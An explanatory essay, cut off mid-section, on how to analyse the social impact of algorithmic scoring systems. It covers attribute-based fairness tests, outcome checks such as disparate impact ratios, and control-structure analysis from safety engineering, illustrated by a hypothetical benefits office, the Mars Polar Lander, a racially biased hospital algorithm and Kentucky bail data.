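# Instrumental and extensional analysis of social impact in algorithmic systems

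## The claim and the terms it rests on

Hospitals, public agencies, employers and police forces use software to score people. A score may estimate the chance that a patient will misuse a drug or that a benefit claim contains an error, and somebody then acts on it. Social impact analysis means finding out how such a system affects people, particularly whether it harms some groups more than others. An analyst can examine the scores, the outcomes for people, or the chain of staff, rules and software that links scores to outcomes.

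*Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies safety engineering, which aims to prevent deaths from systems such as aircraft and reactors, to machine learning (ML, software that derives its behaviour from data). Its case studies are drug-misuse scores and police face recognition. Jatho and colleagues write in one sentence that "social impact analysis is often done only instrumentally", for example by "examining the dependence of the score on protected attributes", or else "extensionally", for example by "examining outcomes only at the whole-system level". A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race, sex or age, on which law or ethics forbids certain distinctions. Before turning to their own method, they add that such analysis is often ad hoc, or that people treat it as impossible because the systems are so complex.

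Jatho and colleagues offer no survey of practice to support the word "often", and they don't explain what either kind of analysis would miss. Their earlier case study, *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* (2022), makes a similar complaint about existing approaches ("largely disjointed, ad-hoc and of unknown effectiveness"), also in passing. Anyone who wants to assess the claim has to piece the argument together from the rest of the 2023 paper and the safety literature behind it. The word "only" matters because Jatho and colleagues accept that tests of single components help, but object that no repeatable way of combining such tests into a case for a system's safety has caught on.

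### Three analyses of one benefits office

In a fictional but realistic example, a state pays a disability allowance and uses software to score each application from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error. If the score is 70 or above, a caseworker writes to the applicant asking for more documents. If nothing arrives within 14 days, the application lapses. Once a year, the developers retrain the software on the closed files, counting lapsed applications as erroneous.

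An **attribute check** (instrumental analysis) tests whether a model's score depends on a protected attribute, directly or through other inputs. The analyst takes an application, changes only the applicant's ethnicity and runs the model again. She also looks for inputs that could indirectly indicate ethnicity, such as a postcode. Suppose that in the office's first year the score doesn't change and she finds no such inputs, so the software passes.

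In an **outcome check** (extensional analysis), the analyst examines what the whole system produces without modeling how it does so. Here she counts the eligible applicants who receive the allowance and finds 900 of 1,000 from the majority but 700 of 1,000 from a minority. (Counting the people the software flags would be narrower, since a flag is not yet a refusal.) She now knows that something is wrong and roughly how large the problem is, but not where in the office it happens.

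**Control-structure analysis** examines who or what controls what in a system, with what feedback, and how that control can lead to harm. The analyst draws the office as a set of loops and asks how each step could go wrong. The score directs the caseworker's attention, the caseworker acts on the claim by sending a letter, and the applicant's reply is the feedback. But the office prints its letters in one language, and an applicant who cannot read hers doesn't answer. The caseworker takes her silence for an admission. The developers find one more "erroneous" claim in the files and train the software to flag people like her, so the next attribute check may well fail where this one passed. All of this happens with everybody following instructions. The analyst could have worked it out from the office's procedures before the first letter went out, whereas the count was possible only after people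 had lost their money.

In a variant of this case, the letters are in every language but the post is slow everywhere, and 200 of every 1,000 eligible applicants in each group lose the allowance. The score reveals no problem, and a comparison of the groups shows no gap. An outcome check could still find the harm if somebody thought to count eligible people whose claims had lapsed, but the office's own files list those people as errors. The complaint of Jatho and colleagues is strongest here. However, their preferred analysis describes how people could come to harm, and someone still has to count how often they do. Jatho and colleagues accept this when they write that it matters how often a system enters the dangerous states an analysis has identified.

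### The two words

"Extensional" comes from logic, where a term's extension is the set of things it applies to. Two procedures are extensionally equal if they always give the same output for the same input, however differently they work inside. Extensional analysis means judging a system by its outputs. Two benefits offices that refuse exactly the same people are therefore extensionally equal, even if one refuses them after a hearing and the other because it lost their letters.

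"Instrumental" is less clear, because Jatho and colleagues never define it and use it more broadly than their example suggests. In their introduction, it describes changes to single components that aim to raise some performance measure or improve one aspect of ML development. They think technical assessment concentrates on component-based properties, among which they list robustness, explainability and "simplistic fairness metrics". They also endorse Raji and Dobbe's earlier criticism that a much-cited 2016 list of AI safety problems was too instrumental in this sense. The most natural reading is that testing whether a score depends on race is instrumental because the analyst treats the score as a single instrument, to be inspected and corrected on its own.

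Jatho and colleagues object to judging a whole system by its outcomes alone. Their phrase "only at the whole-system level" can be misread as an objection to system-level analysis, but in their introduction they insist that social and ethical harms emerge at the system level and that analysts must deal with them there. An outcome check treats the system as a closed box and records what comes out. Jatho and colleagues want analysts to keep the whole system in view and also follow how its parts act on one another.

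### Systems and their parts

Jatho and colleagues define a **sociotechnical system** as a collection of interacting organisational, human and technical components. In the benefits office, these include the software, the caseworkers, the 14-day rule, the post and the yearly retraining. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023) also locates harm in this wider system. It defines harm as the adverse experiences people have when a system operates in the world, which arise from the interplay of technical components with differences of power in society. The paper reviews 172 articles and frameworks and sorts the harms found there into five kinds, which Jatho and colleagues used as the basis for their own lists of harms. These categories help identify harms that payment records miss. An applicant who loses her allowance suffers an allocative harm, while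 one who gets it after three rounds of letters suffers a quality-of-service harm, even though she counts as a success in a table of payments.

An **emergent property** is a property of a whole system that arises from the interaction of its parts and belongs to none of them alone. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) uses the example of a valve in a nuclear power plant. An engineer can examine the valve and say how reliable it is, but it makes no sense to ask how safe it is without knowing what it connects to and what the plant does when it opens or sticks. The plant's safety depends on relations between its parts, and those relations are absent when a part is examined on its own.

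The example depends on the difference between reliability and safety, which are easy to confuse. Leveson and colleagues define reliability as the probability that a component does what its specification requires, over time and under given conditions. Safety is freedom from unacceptable losses. A chemical plant can make its product consistently while poisoning the neighbours, which makes it reliable but unsafe. An unbuilt plant is safe because it causes no losses, but it also produces nothing. Engineers long tried to make systems safe by making each part less likely to fail and adding spare parts to reduce the effect when one did.

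The sociologist Charles Perrow attacked that approach in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes his verdict on that accident: "The system caused the accident, not the operators". Perrow argued that in some technologies the parts interact in ways nobody can fully anticipate (interactive complexity), and trouble in one part reaches the next before anyone can step in (tight coupling). Small failures then combine into large ones, and spare parts may make things worse because they add complexity. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup O-ring (a rubber seal), and confidence in it helped persuade managers to launch in the cold. Both O-rings failed together. Perrow concluded that accidents in such technologies are inevitable, and in that sense normal.

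Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued that an accident can happen even when every part works, whereas Perrow's accidents still begin with something breaking.

### The Mars Polar Lander

The usual example is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost on 3 December 1999. JPL managed the mission, and its *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) reconstructs the loss in detail. The lander was to descend by parachute, unfold three legs at about 1,500 metres and use its engines for the final descent. A magnetic sensor in each leg would signal contact with the ground. The software had to cut the engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, or the craft might tip over. It read the sensors 100 times a second and treated two positive readings in a row as a landing.

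Unfolding the legs jolted the sensors. In most tests the jolt produced a false signal, typically lasting 5 to 33 milliseconds, and any signal of 20 milliseconds or more always gave two positive readings. The software then stored the result "landed" and never cleared it. About a minute later, at 40 metres, it began to act on the leg data. It first checked whether any sensor was stuck in the "on" position. None was, since the jolt had long passed, so it marked the sensors as healthy, read the stored "landed" and shut down the engines. The lander would have struck the ground at about 22 metres a second instead of the planned 2.4. Because the craft sent no data during its descent, JPL's review board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt that this was the cause.

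Leveson and colleagues hold that nothing failed. In their account, the sensor noise was normal, the software did what its requirements specified, and the designers had overlooked an interaction between the two. JPL's board, however, wrote of "software errors", and NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) attributes the underlying cause to inadequate software design and testing. JPL's board found that the requirements for the whole spacecraft did forbid any use of the sensor data until shortly before landing, but the specification the programmers worked from omitted this rule. The software therefore met its own specification but violated the spacecraft's requirements, and whether it "failed" depends on which document it is judged against. Testing the software against its own specification could not have exposed the gap. A test with real landing legs might have,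 but when engineers ran one in 1998 the sensors were wired incorrectly, and nobody repeated it after the wiring was fixed.

The lander's history counts against the claim by Jatho and colleagues that methods that consider only components and their failures "cannot foresee" accidents like this one. In fault-tree analysis, one of the component-level methods they name, engineers start from an accident and work back to the events that could cause it. Before the landing, a JPL team of more than 50 senior experts drew up a fault tree that listed a premature touchdown signal as a possible cause. The contractor's description of the software's design and testing then reassured the team, but that description turned out to be wrong.

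### From safety to fairness

Perrow and Leveson also disagree about whether such accidents can be prevented. The proposal of Jatho and colleagues depends on the answer, because mapping the controls of a benefits office will not prevent much if accidents in complex systems are inevitable. Leveson and colleagues reply that Perrow's scheme predicts accidents poorly. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which he placed fairly low, has always been dangerous. Perrow himself conceded that he might have inferred an industry's complexity from a rough idea of its accident record. Design choices also affect safety. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake.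 In a line from her own book, which the essay *System safety* (2018) reproduces, Leveson writes, "Safety is reformulated as a control problem rather than a reliability problem."

Jatho and colleagues cite Perrow for the diagnosis and take the remedy from Leveson. Their appendix still contains a working note that if accidents are so normal, "then they are identifiable and solvable", which is nearly the opposite of what Perrow concluded.

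They extend the argument from safety to fairness by treating social and ethical harms as hazards of the same kind as a crash. This works well for the unread letter, because no single part of the office is at fault. It works less well for a score that adds ten points for belonging to a minority, because a score can be discriminatory on its own, unlike a valve, which is neither safe nor unsafe until it is installed. Most people would call that score unfair before any caseworker had acted on it, and an attribute check would expose it directly.

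## Testing whether a score depends on a protected attribute

It is easy to see that a score depends on a protected attribute when its formula adds ten points for belonging to a minority. But few ML models have a formula that a person can usefully read, and a model's score can also depend on group membership through inputs that never mention it. Researchers have therefore devised several ways to test for this dependence, which differ in the data they need and in what passing the test shows.

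Baumann (2025) explains in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that developers typically take past cases with known features X and a known outcome Y, such as whether a borrower repaid, and fit a function that predicts Y from X. Y is still unknown for a new person, so the organisation acts on the prediction, in the simplest case by comparing it with a threshold. Below, R is the score and G is the protected attribute, with values A and B for two groups. P(R | G) is the probability of a score given the group.

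### Removing the attribute

The simplest precaution is to delete G from the inputs, so that R = f(X) and X does not contain G. An analyst can confirm this from the list of inputs alone, but learns little more than that the model doesn't read the attribute directly. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints two papers that explain why. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018) observe that an address often predicts race quite accurately. Kusner and Loftus (2020) add that a person's number of previous offences, which might seem a legitimate input to a parole model, can reflect past bias in policing. Developers then have to choose between throwing out nearly all their data and keeping biased data.

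Deleting the attribute can also do harm. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, built two models of ten-year colorectal cancer risk from the records of 77,836 adults, 69.1% of them Black. One model left race out. The other included it and let the effect of family history differ by race. A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% among White participants but made no difference among Black participants, who more often did not know their family's history. The lack of a reported family history is therefore weaker evidence of low risk for a Black patient. The race-blind model could not account for this and underestimated Black participants' risk. Black participants made up 66.1% of the half that this model ranked as most at risk, compared with 74.4% when the model included race. Including race improved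 accuracy only slightly, so the main effect would be on who gets screened.

### Comparing scores between groups

An analyst who has the scores and each person's group can test whether the two are statistically independent:

P(R = r | G = A) = P(R = r | G = B), for every score r.

This condition is called demographic parity. Testing it requires no outcome data, so the analyst can use a list of applicants before anyone acts on the scores. Passing the test shows that both groups receive the same distribution of scores, but not that they should. If one group is sicker, equal scores understate its need. Loftus and colleagues also point out that enforcing parity can mean treating similar people differently because of their group.

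A gap between small groups may be due to chance. Ferrara (2026) argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that the usual practice of comparing one figure with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses real gaps in large ones. He proposes significance tests that adapt to group size and identify where there is too little data to support any conclusion.

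If the analyst also knows what happened to people afterwards, she can compare those who had the same outcome:

P(R = r | G = A, Y = y) = P(R = r | G = B, Y = y).

Researchers call this equalised odds. A pass establishes that, among people who in fact repaid their loans (or in fact fell ill), the score carries no further information about their group. Calibration turns the condition round:

P(Y = y | G = A, R = r) = P(Y = y | G = B, R = r).

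Calibration requires a given score to correspond to the same risk in both groups. This usually conflicts with equalised odds, which requires the same error rates in both groups. Suppose 50 of 100 people in group A and 20 of 100 in group B will default on a loan, and a model flags 80% of future defaulters and 20% of everyone else in each group. The model satisfies equalised odds. But in group A it flags 40 defaulters and 10 others, so 80% of the people it flags will default, while in group B it flags 16 defaulters and 16 others, so only half will.

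This conflict lay behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica showed that COMPAS violated equalised odds, and its maker, Northpointe, answered that it was calibrated. As Loftus and colleagues recount, later proofs showed that no score can satisfy both conditions except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or groups with equal rates of the outcome. An analyst therefore has to decide which kind of error matters more in the case at hand, since the formulas don't determine this.

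### Changing an input and rerunning the model

The test that the analyst ran in the benefits office compares two scores for one person:

f(X, A) = f(X, B).

An auditor who can run the model can change the protected attribute and check whether the score changes, without needing data on outcomes. If the score stays the same, the attribute itself has no effect in the cases she tried. If the developers have already deleted the attribute, the score can't change, so she learns nothing. She can then change something that signals the attribute, such as a name. Kusner and Loftus describe a version for human decision-makers, in which researchers show health professionals two patient profiles, one with a name common among Americans of Chinese descent and the other with a name common among Americans of African descent. If the recommendations match, the researchers can rule out names as a source of bias.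 But ethnicity involves far more than a name, and most of it is harder to swap, so such experiments can underestimate discrimination.

Measures of influence show how much each input contributes to a score. The most common is the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. For an input j,

φ(j) = average over all orderings of [v(S with j) − v(S)],

where S is the set of inputs that come before j in the ordering and v(S) is the model's expected score when only those inputs are known. The analyst needs the model and a representative sample of inputs. The result is a breakdown of each person's score: so many points from income, so many from postcode.

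Ferrara turns these breakdowns into a test by training a second model to guess people's group from the contributions alone. If it does better than chance, he concludes that the first model treats the groups differently. This detects biases that a comparison of average scores would miss because they cancel out, as when schooling adds five points to group B's average and postcode takes five away. However, the test is very strict and can flag differences that few people would call discrimination. If people in B are older and a cancer score rises with age, for example, the second model can guess the group from the age contribution.

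Another of his tests deals with this problem. The analyst lists the legitimate inputs L and checks whether the score is independent of the protected attribute given L. In outline, she removes from both the score and the attribute whatever L can predict, then measures whether the remainders are associated. The method works on a closed commercial model because it requires only inputs, attributes and the resulting ranking, but someone must first decide which inputs belong in L.

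### Causal tests

Causal tests make that decision explicit. The analyst draws a graph in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. In an example from Kusner and Loftus, an applicant's country of origin affects both religion and the chance of getting a visa, and religion and type of work affect the visa too. A score is counterfactually fair if a person would have received the same score had the attribute been different:

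P(R[G←A] = r | X = x, G = A) = P(R[G←B] = r | X = x, G = A).

The arrow in brackets means "with the group set to". Setting the group can also change the variables that depend on it in the graph. In the causal test, changing an applicant's country may therefore change their religion too, whereas editing only the country field and rerunning the model leaves religion as it was. An algorithm that used only type of work would pass the test, because neither country nor religion affects work in this graph.

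The graph also lets the analyst permit some paths and forbid others. Gender may influence which subject a student applies to study, and the subject may influence the chance of admission. An analyst who considers this path legitimate holds the subject fixed and varies gender along every other path. An analyst who thinks schools steer girls away from certain subjects forbids this path as well. These two analysts can agree on the data and still disagree about whether the score is fair.

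The analyst has to supply the graph for this test, and Kusner and Loftus stress that many graphs can fit the same data. Records generated by their visa example could look identical to records from a world where religion has no effect on visas. The analyst must therefore also use experiments or expert knowledge to choose a graph, and if she chooses the wrong one, a score that depends on the protected attribute could still pass.

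### A score that predicts the wrong thing

Organisations often can't observe the outcome they care about, so they train their software on a **proxy**, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Suppose groups A and B are equally ill, but care for a person in B costs 80% of what it costs for an equally ill person in A, perhaps because people in B find it harder to see a doctor. The software predicts cost perfectly and flags everyone with a predicted cost above 90 for extra help.

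| Group | Need | Cost and score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 90 | 90 | at the cut-off |
| A | 100 | 100 | flagged |
| B | 100 | 80 | missed |
| B | 112.5 | 90 | at the cut-off |

The developers never gave the model anyone's group, because past bills were enough to predict future ones. The software therefore passes the first check, and rerunning it with the group changed does not change the score. It also passes both equalised odds and calibration if Y is cost, since everyone who costs 80 scores 80. If Y is need, it fails both, because a need of 100 produces a score of 100 in group A and 80 in group B.

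A plain comparison of scores would show a 20% gap, which a manager might attribute to B's lower bills. If people in B were also 25% sicker, the gap would disappear (1.25 × 0.8 = 1), and the software would pass that test too while still missing the person in B with a need of 100. A causal test finds the error only if the analyst includes a path from group through access to care to cost in the causal model and treats that path as impermissible.

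### The hospital algorithm

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, found almost exactly this in American hospitals. Many health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing attention and appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to choose patients. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people a year. In the health system they studied, patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically identified for the programme, and doctors received a prompt to consider it for those above the 55th.

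Outsiders rarely see how such software works, but Obermeyer and colleagues had its inputs, its scores, its target and the later medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, covering 2013 to 2015. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The target was the patient's total medical spending in the coming year.

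The software did well on several of the usual tests. Black patients' average score was at the 52nd percentile and White patients' at the 50th. The scores were also roughly calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995.

Obermeyer and colleagues then ran the calibration test again with health in place of cost, and the software failed. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia. The software failed because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the paper lists other obstacles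 to care, including transport, work, childcare and distrust of doctors. Black patients in the sample were also sicker overall (1.9 chronic illnesses against 1.2), which helps explain why the average scores were nearly equal, as in the variant above.

To estimate the effect on who gets a place, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients above the threshold for sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. Real software probably couldn't achieve an increase this large, because the simulation sorted patients by the illnesses they turned out to have.

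A second experiment gives a more realistic figure. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models without race, changing only the target. Among patients with the top 3% of scores in data not used for training, 14.1% were Black when the target was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the target reduced accuracy only a little. The patients chosen by the illness model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those chosen by the total-cost model, but for 14.8% of chronic illness, compared with 10.5%.

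Doctors had the final say on enrolment and could have corrected for bias in the scores. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random. The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but by its own significance test, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

The software's maker repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more chronic illnesses in total than White patients. When the researchers and the maker replaced the cost target with an index that combined health and cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

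### Later findings

A better target isn't always available. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, consider developers who have only the proxy, and they challenge the common advice to give a model every available input. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the proxy, Z an extra input and X the remaining inputs. They prove, for models in which Z enters linearly, that leaving Z out reduces the average squared error on Y if

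E[Cov(Y, Z | X)] and E[Cov(Y′, Z | X)] have opposite signs.

That is, among people who are otherwise alike, Z rises with the proxy but falls with the true outcome, or the reverse. The paper's example is a model that predicts arrests as a proxy for crime. If districts differ little in actual crime, then of two people with the same arrest record, the one who lives in a more heavily policed district has probably committed fewer offences, because police there catch a larger share of offences. That person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the district to the model therefore improves its prediction of arrests but worsens its prediction of crime.

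Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then tested the idea on a synthetic version of the hospital data, which Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. Both of their models predicted cost. At every programme size, the model without past costs and demographic details found more patients who would have at least three chronic illnesses the next year, and more Black patients. The model without race, which also lacked many other inputs, therefore did better here, whereas removing race made the cancer model worse. The results probably differed because the cancer model predicted cancer itself, while the hospital models predicted cost as a proxy for health needs.

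Including race as an input doesn't fix a model that predicts the wrong outcome. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that uses age, race and body mass index to predict whether a doctor has diagnosed diabetes. The model underestimates risk for every group when checked against a measure that also counts blood tests, and most of all for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. The hospital study's count of chronic illnesses may have the same problem because it relies on recorded diagnoses. If Black patients' illnesses more often go undiagnosed, the true gap is larger than the one Obermeyer and colleagues measured.

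The same mistake can also occur in the check. *Screening for the high-need population* examined whether Vanderbilt University Medical Center's records identified high-need patients equally well across races. It found no significant difference and called the result reassuring. But the programme defined high need as recent heavy use of healthcare, so a patient who needed care but never got it would not have counted as high-need.

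### What a pass leaves open

All of these tests require an analyst to choose an outcome, and the formulas can't determine which one is right. The hospital software passed with cost as the outcome and failed with health. Health isn't quite the right outcome either. The programme is supposed to help people, and Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the sickest patients will benefit most. Jatho and colleagues report a similar mismatch between goal and target in drug monitoring.

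The tests also don't measure the effects of using the score. In the benefits office, the software passed in its first year, when people were already losing their allowance because of the letters. Causal graphs can include such effects. Kusner and Loftus sketch one in which a scholarship algorithm affects how many hours a single parent must work, which in turn affects her grades and her chance of getting into law school. But the analyst then has to model the student's life and the law school as well as the score.

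Finally, the tests miss harms that affect everyone equally, as the slow post did in the benefits office. If care cost 80% of need for both groups A and B, the hospital-style software above would pass every test, including independence given need, but would still miss everyone with a need between 90 and 112.5. Miscalculations can also affect every ethnic group equally. Australia's "robodebt" system, which Baumann lists among the best-known failures, miscalculated social security overpayments and was used to pursue vulnerable people for the money.

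Still, attribute checks are precise enough that two analysts with the same model and data should get the same answer, as the software's maker did when it repeated the hospital study. Analysts can also run them early. A hospital could have compared scores with health in its old records before the software denied anyone a place. The result can also help them find a fix. Jatho and colleagues themselves accept that low-level decisions about data and models have "significant impacts on whole-system properties", and the choice of target is one of those decisions. The hospital's problem came from unequal access to care, which is outside the software, but changing the target removed most of the measured gap.

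## How checks on whole-system outcomes work and what they hide

To check outcomes, an analyst needs records of what happened to people, but not access to the software. She can use the records to calculate the overall level of an outcome or the gap between groups.

### Levels

The simplest level is a rate:

harm rate = people harmed / people exposed.

The harm might be a death, a lost allowance or a month in jail. Error rates are levels too, but they also require the truth about each case. Suppose judges jail defendants they expect to miss their court date:

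false positive rate = people jailed who would have appeared / all people who would have appeared.

Nobody can observe how often jailed defendants would have skipped court if released, so the analyst has to estimate it from similar defendants whom judges did release.

A measure of total benefit subtracts harms from gains, which requires a common scale. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, reports the gains and harms of a Kentucky programme separately. The programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without money bail, the sum a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. It cut total hours in detention by 43% and raised missed court appearances by 3.3 percentage points. Rearrests rose by 0.7 points, which could be chance. Judging whether the programme was worthwhile requires deciding how many hours in jail are equivalent to one missed court date.

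All three figures are changes from an estimate of what would have happened without the programme. The level of an outcome is hard to interpret without such a baseline. If 200 of every 1,000 eligible applicants lose a disability allowance, the analyst needs to know how many lost it before the office bought its software, or how many lose it elsewhere.

### Gaps between groups

The best-known measure of a gap is the **disparate impact ratio**:

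ratio = (selected in group A / applicants in group A) / (selected in reference group / applicants in reference group).

The ratio requires only four counts: the number of people who applied and the number selected, for each of two groups. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment law, a ratio below 0.80 relative to the most successful group is commonly treated as a warning sign. A low ratio doesn't settle whether the employer broke the law. *Algorithmic Racial Discrimination* (Kassam and Marino, 2022) gives the example of a strength test that more men than women pass. A fire service may use the test because the job requires strength, but a school may not use it to hire teachers.

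The rule comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose future is in doubt. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which gives legal advice within the US Justice Department, concluded that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law in the workplace, plans to rescind its interpretive rules, and the National Law Review reports a projected date of January 2027. Employers will still be liable for disparate impact without the Guidelines, according to Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026), and anyone could still apply the rule's arithmetic to any selection process.

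In the benefits office, 700 of 1,000 eligible minority applicants and 900 of 1,000 eligible majority applicants received the allowance, so the ratio of success rates is 0.70 / 0.90 = 0.78. If the office paid 20 more minority applicants, the ratio would reach 0.80 and the warning would disappear, but 280 minority applicants would still not receive the allowance, compared with 100 majority applicants. When most applicants succeed, the same gap looks smaller as a ratio of success rates (here 0.80) than as a ratio of failure rates (here 2.8).

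An analyst can also subtract one group's error rate from the other's. This is the equalised-odds comparison from the previous section, applied to the final decision instead of the score. The two results can differ because, even when the score's error rates are equal across groups, a judge may overrule it differently for each group.

### Gaps that cancel out

Suppose 500 women and 500 men apply for each of two types of job.

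| Job | Women selected | Men selected | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 30 (6%) | 50 (10%) | 0.6 |
| Second | 70 (14%) | 50 (10%) | 1.4 |
| Both | 100 (10%) | 100 (10%) | 1.0 |

The overall ratio is perfect, but women do badly in the first job and men do badly in the second, where their rate is 0.71 of the women's. An employer who reported only the bottom row would hide two gaps that each cross the warning mark. Women who missed out on the first job aren't helped when other women get the second, particularly if the first pays better.

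Totals can also show a gap that no single job has. Suppose 5% of applicants get one job and 20% get another, at the same rates for women and men. If 800 women and 200 men apply for the first, and 200 women and 800 men for the second, then 80 women and 170 men succeed, so the women's overall success rate is 0.47 times the men's. The gap may still be a problem, for instance if recruiters steer women towards the more competitive job, but the selection step doesn't cause it.

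Calculating the ratio separately for each job would help, but only if each job has enough applicants. With a tenth as many, the ratio of 0.6 in the first job would mean three women and five men, and a difference of two people could easily be luck. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Two sexes, five ethnic groups, four age bands and ten jobs make 400 combinations, many of them with almost no applicants.

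The analyst therefore has to choose which groups to compare, and may choose badly. The economist Jennifer Doleac and the legal scholar Megan Stevenson simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had fully followed sentencing recommendations based on an algorithm. Racial gaps might have grown slightly, but the largest change would have been a rise in the relative incarceration rate of defendants under 23, which a check by race alone would have missed.

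### People who never enter the data

A selection rate is the share of applicants who are chosen, so it leaves out anyone who never applied. Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men are qualified for a job, but the employer's advertising software shows the vacancy to 400 of the women and 800 of the men. Everyone who sees it applies, and the employer hires 10% of each group, which is 40 women and 80 men. The ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's is 1.0 among applicants but 0.5 among all qualified people. Something similar can happen in practice. Kassam and Marino cite a finding that Google's advertising software showed adverts for coaching towards highly paid jobs to men more often than to women.

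People may also stay away because of the system itself. Kassam and Marino discuss a hypothetical insurer whose algorithm learns that visitors to a free website about a genetic mutation later make larger claims, and so charges them more. They warn that such penalties may discourage people from activities that link them with a group. If people with the mutation hear about the insurer's practice, they may avoid the website. Their premiums then look normal, and the insurer's records don't show that they went without medical information.

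In *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Kasy and Abebe (2020) want analysts to measure effects on the whole population, including people the algorithm never processed. This requires a census, a survey or another outside source, because the organisation's own files cover only the people who came to it.

### Delay and feedback

An outcome check also covers a limited period, so it can miss later effects. For example, a count of nights in jail before trial misses any effect on the trial itself, and *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) cites evidence that pretrial detention changes the likelihood of conviction. Harm that starts at one organisation can also appear in another's records. Kassam and Marino relay an argument by the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz that an unfair rejection by an employer can leave someone without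 steady work, which makes insurance and healthcare harder to get, which in turn makes higher education harder to get. The insurer and the university may each predict accurately from a disadvantage that began elsewhere.

Feedback causes a worse problem, because it can make a bad score look good. Kassam and Marino describe a loop from the writer Cathy O'Neil in which a defendant wrongly judged high-risk receives a harsher sentence, and prison then leads to more trouble with the law. Suppose 1,000 defendants each have a 30% chance of a new arrest, and software labels half of them high-risk at random. Judges jail that half, and jail raises their chance to 40%. Later, 200 of the 500 "high-risk" defendants and 150 of the other 500 are arrested again. An analyst who checks the score against these outcomes will conclude that it works. To discover otherwise, she would have to compare defendants with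 the same label whom judges treated differently.

### Harm that falls on everyone

A ratio misses harms like the slow post in the benefits office because equal losses cancel. If a system halves both groups' chances, then

(r_A / 2) / (r_B / 2) = r_A / r_B.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) gives other examples, including demeaning automated job interviews and the lack of any way to appeal, which can be wrong even when they burden every group equally.

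An organisation can improve its ratio by doing harm. If the benefits office turned away 200 more eligible applicants from the majority, 700 of 1,000 in each group would receive the allowance and the ratio would rise from 0.78 to 1.0. Kasy and Abebe cite a similar result for automated classification, where stricter fairness requirements can leave both the advantaged and the disadvantaged group worse off. An analyst who reports a ratio should also report the two rates behind it, because the drop in the majority's rate would show the harm.

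### Harm that nobody records

Measuring the level of an outcome also fails to reveal a harm that nobody records. Overdose statistics count deaths but not patients whose pain goes untreated. Sometimes the records include the people harmed but misdescribe them, as the benefits office's files do with people whose claims lapsed.

Measuring a gap between groups also requires knowing each person's group. In the Kentucky court data, ethnicity is unknown in 26% of cases and only 1.5% of defendants appear as Hispanic. Albright therefore reports no results by ethnicity, and nobody can tell from these records whether Hispanic defendants fared worse. American employers may soon have fewer records of this kind. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the reports in which employers, unions and public bodies set out the make-up of their workforces. This would not change how employers hire, but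 it would make it much harder for outsiders to calculate a ratio.

### A gap without a cause: bail in Kentucky

Even with complete records, an analyst may find a gap and be unable to explain it. The best-documented example is from Kentucky, where courts have since 1976 used a formula to assess defendants before trial. The Minneapolis Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank, reproduces the version in force from 2011 to 2013. That version assigned points for facts about the defendant. A total of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high.

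In June 2011 a new law required judges to consider a defendant's risk level when they set bail. It recommended release without money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants, but judges could overrule the recommendation.

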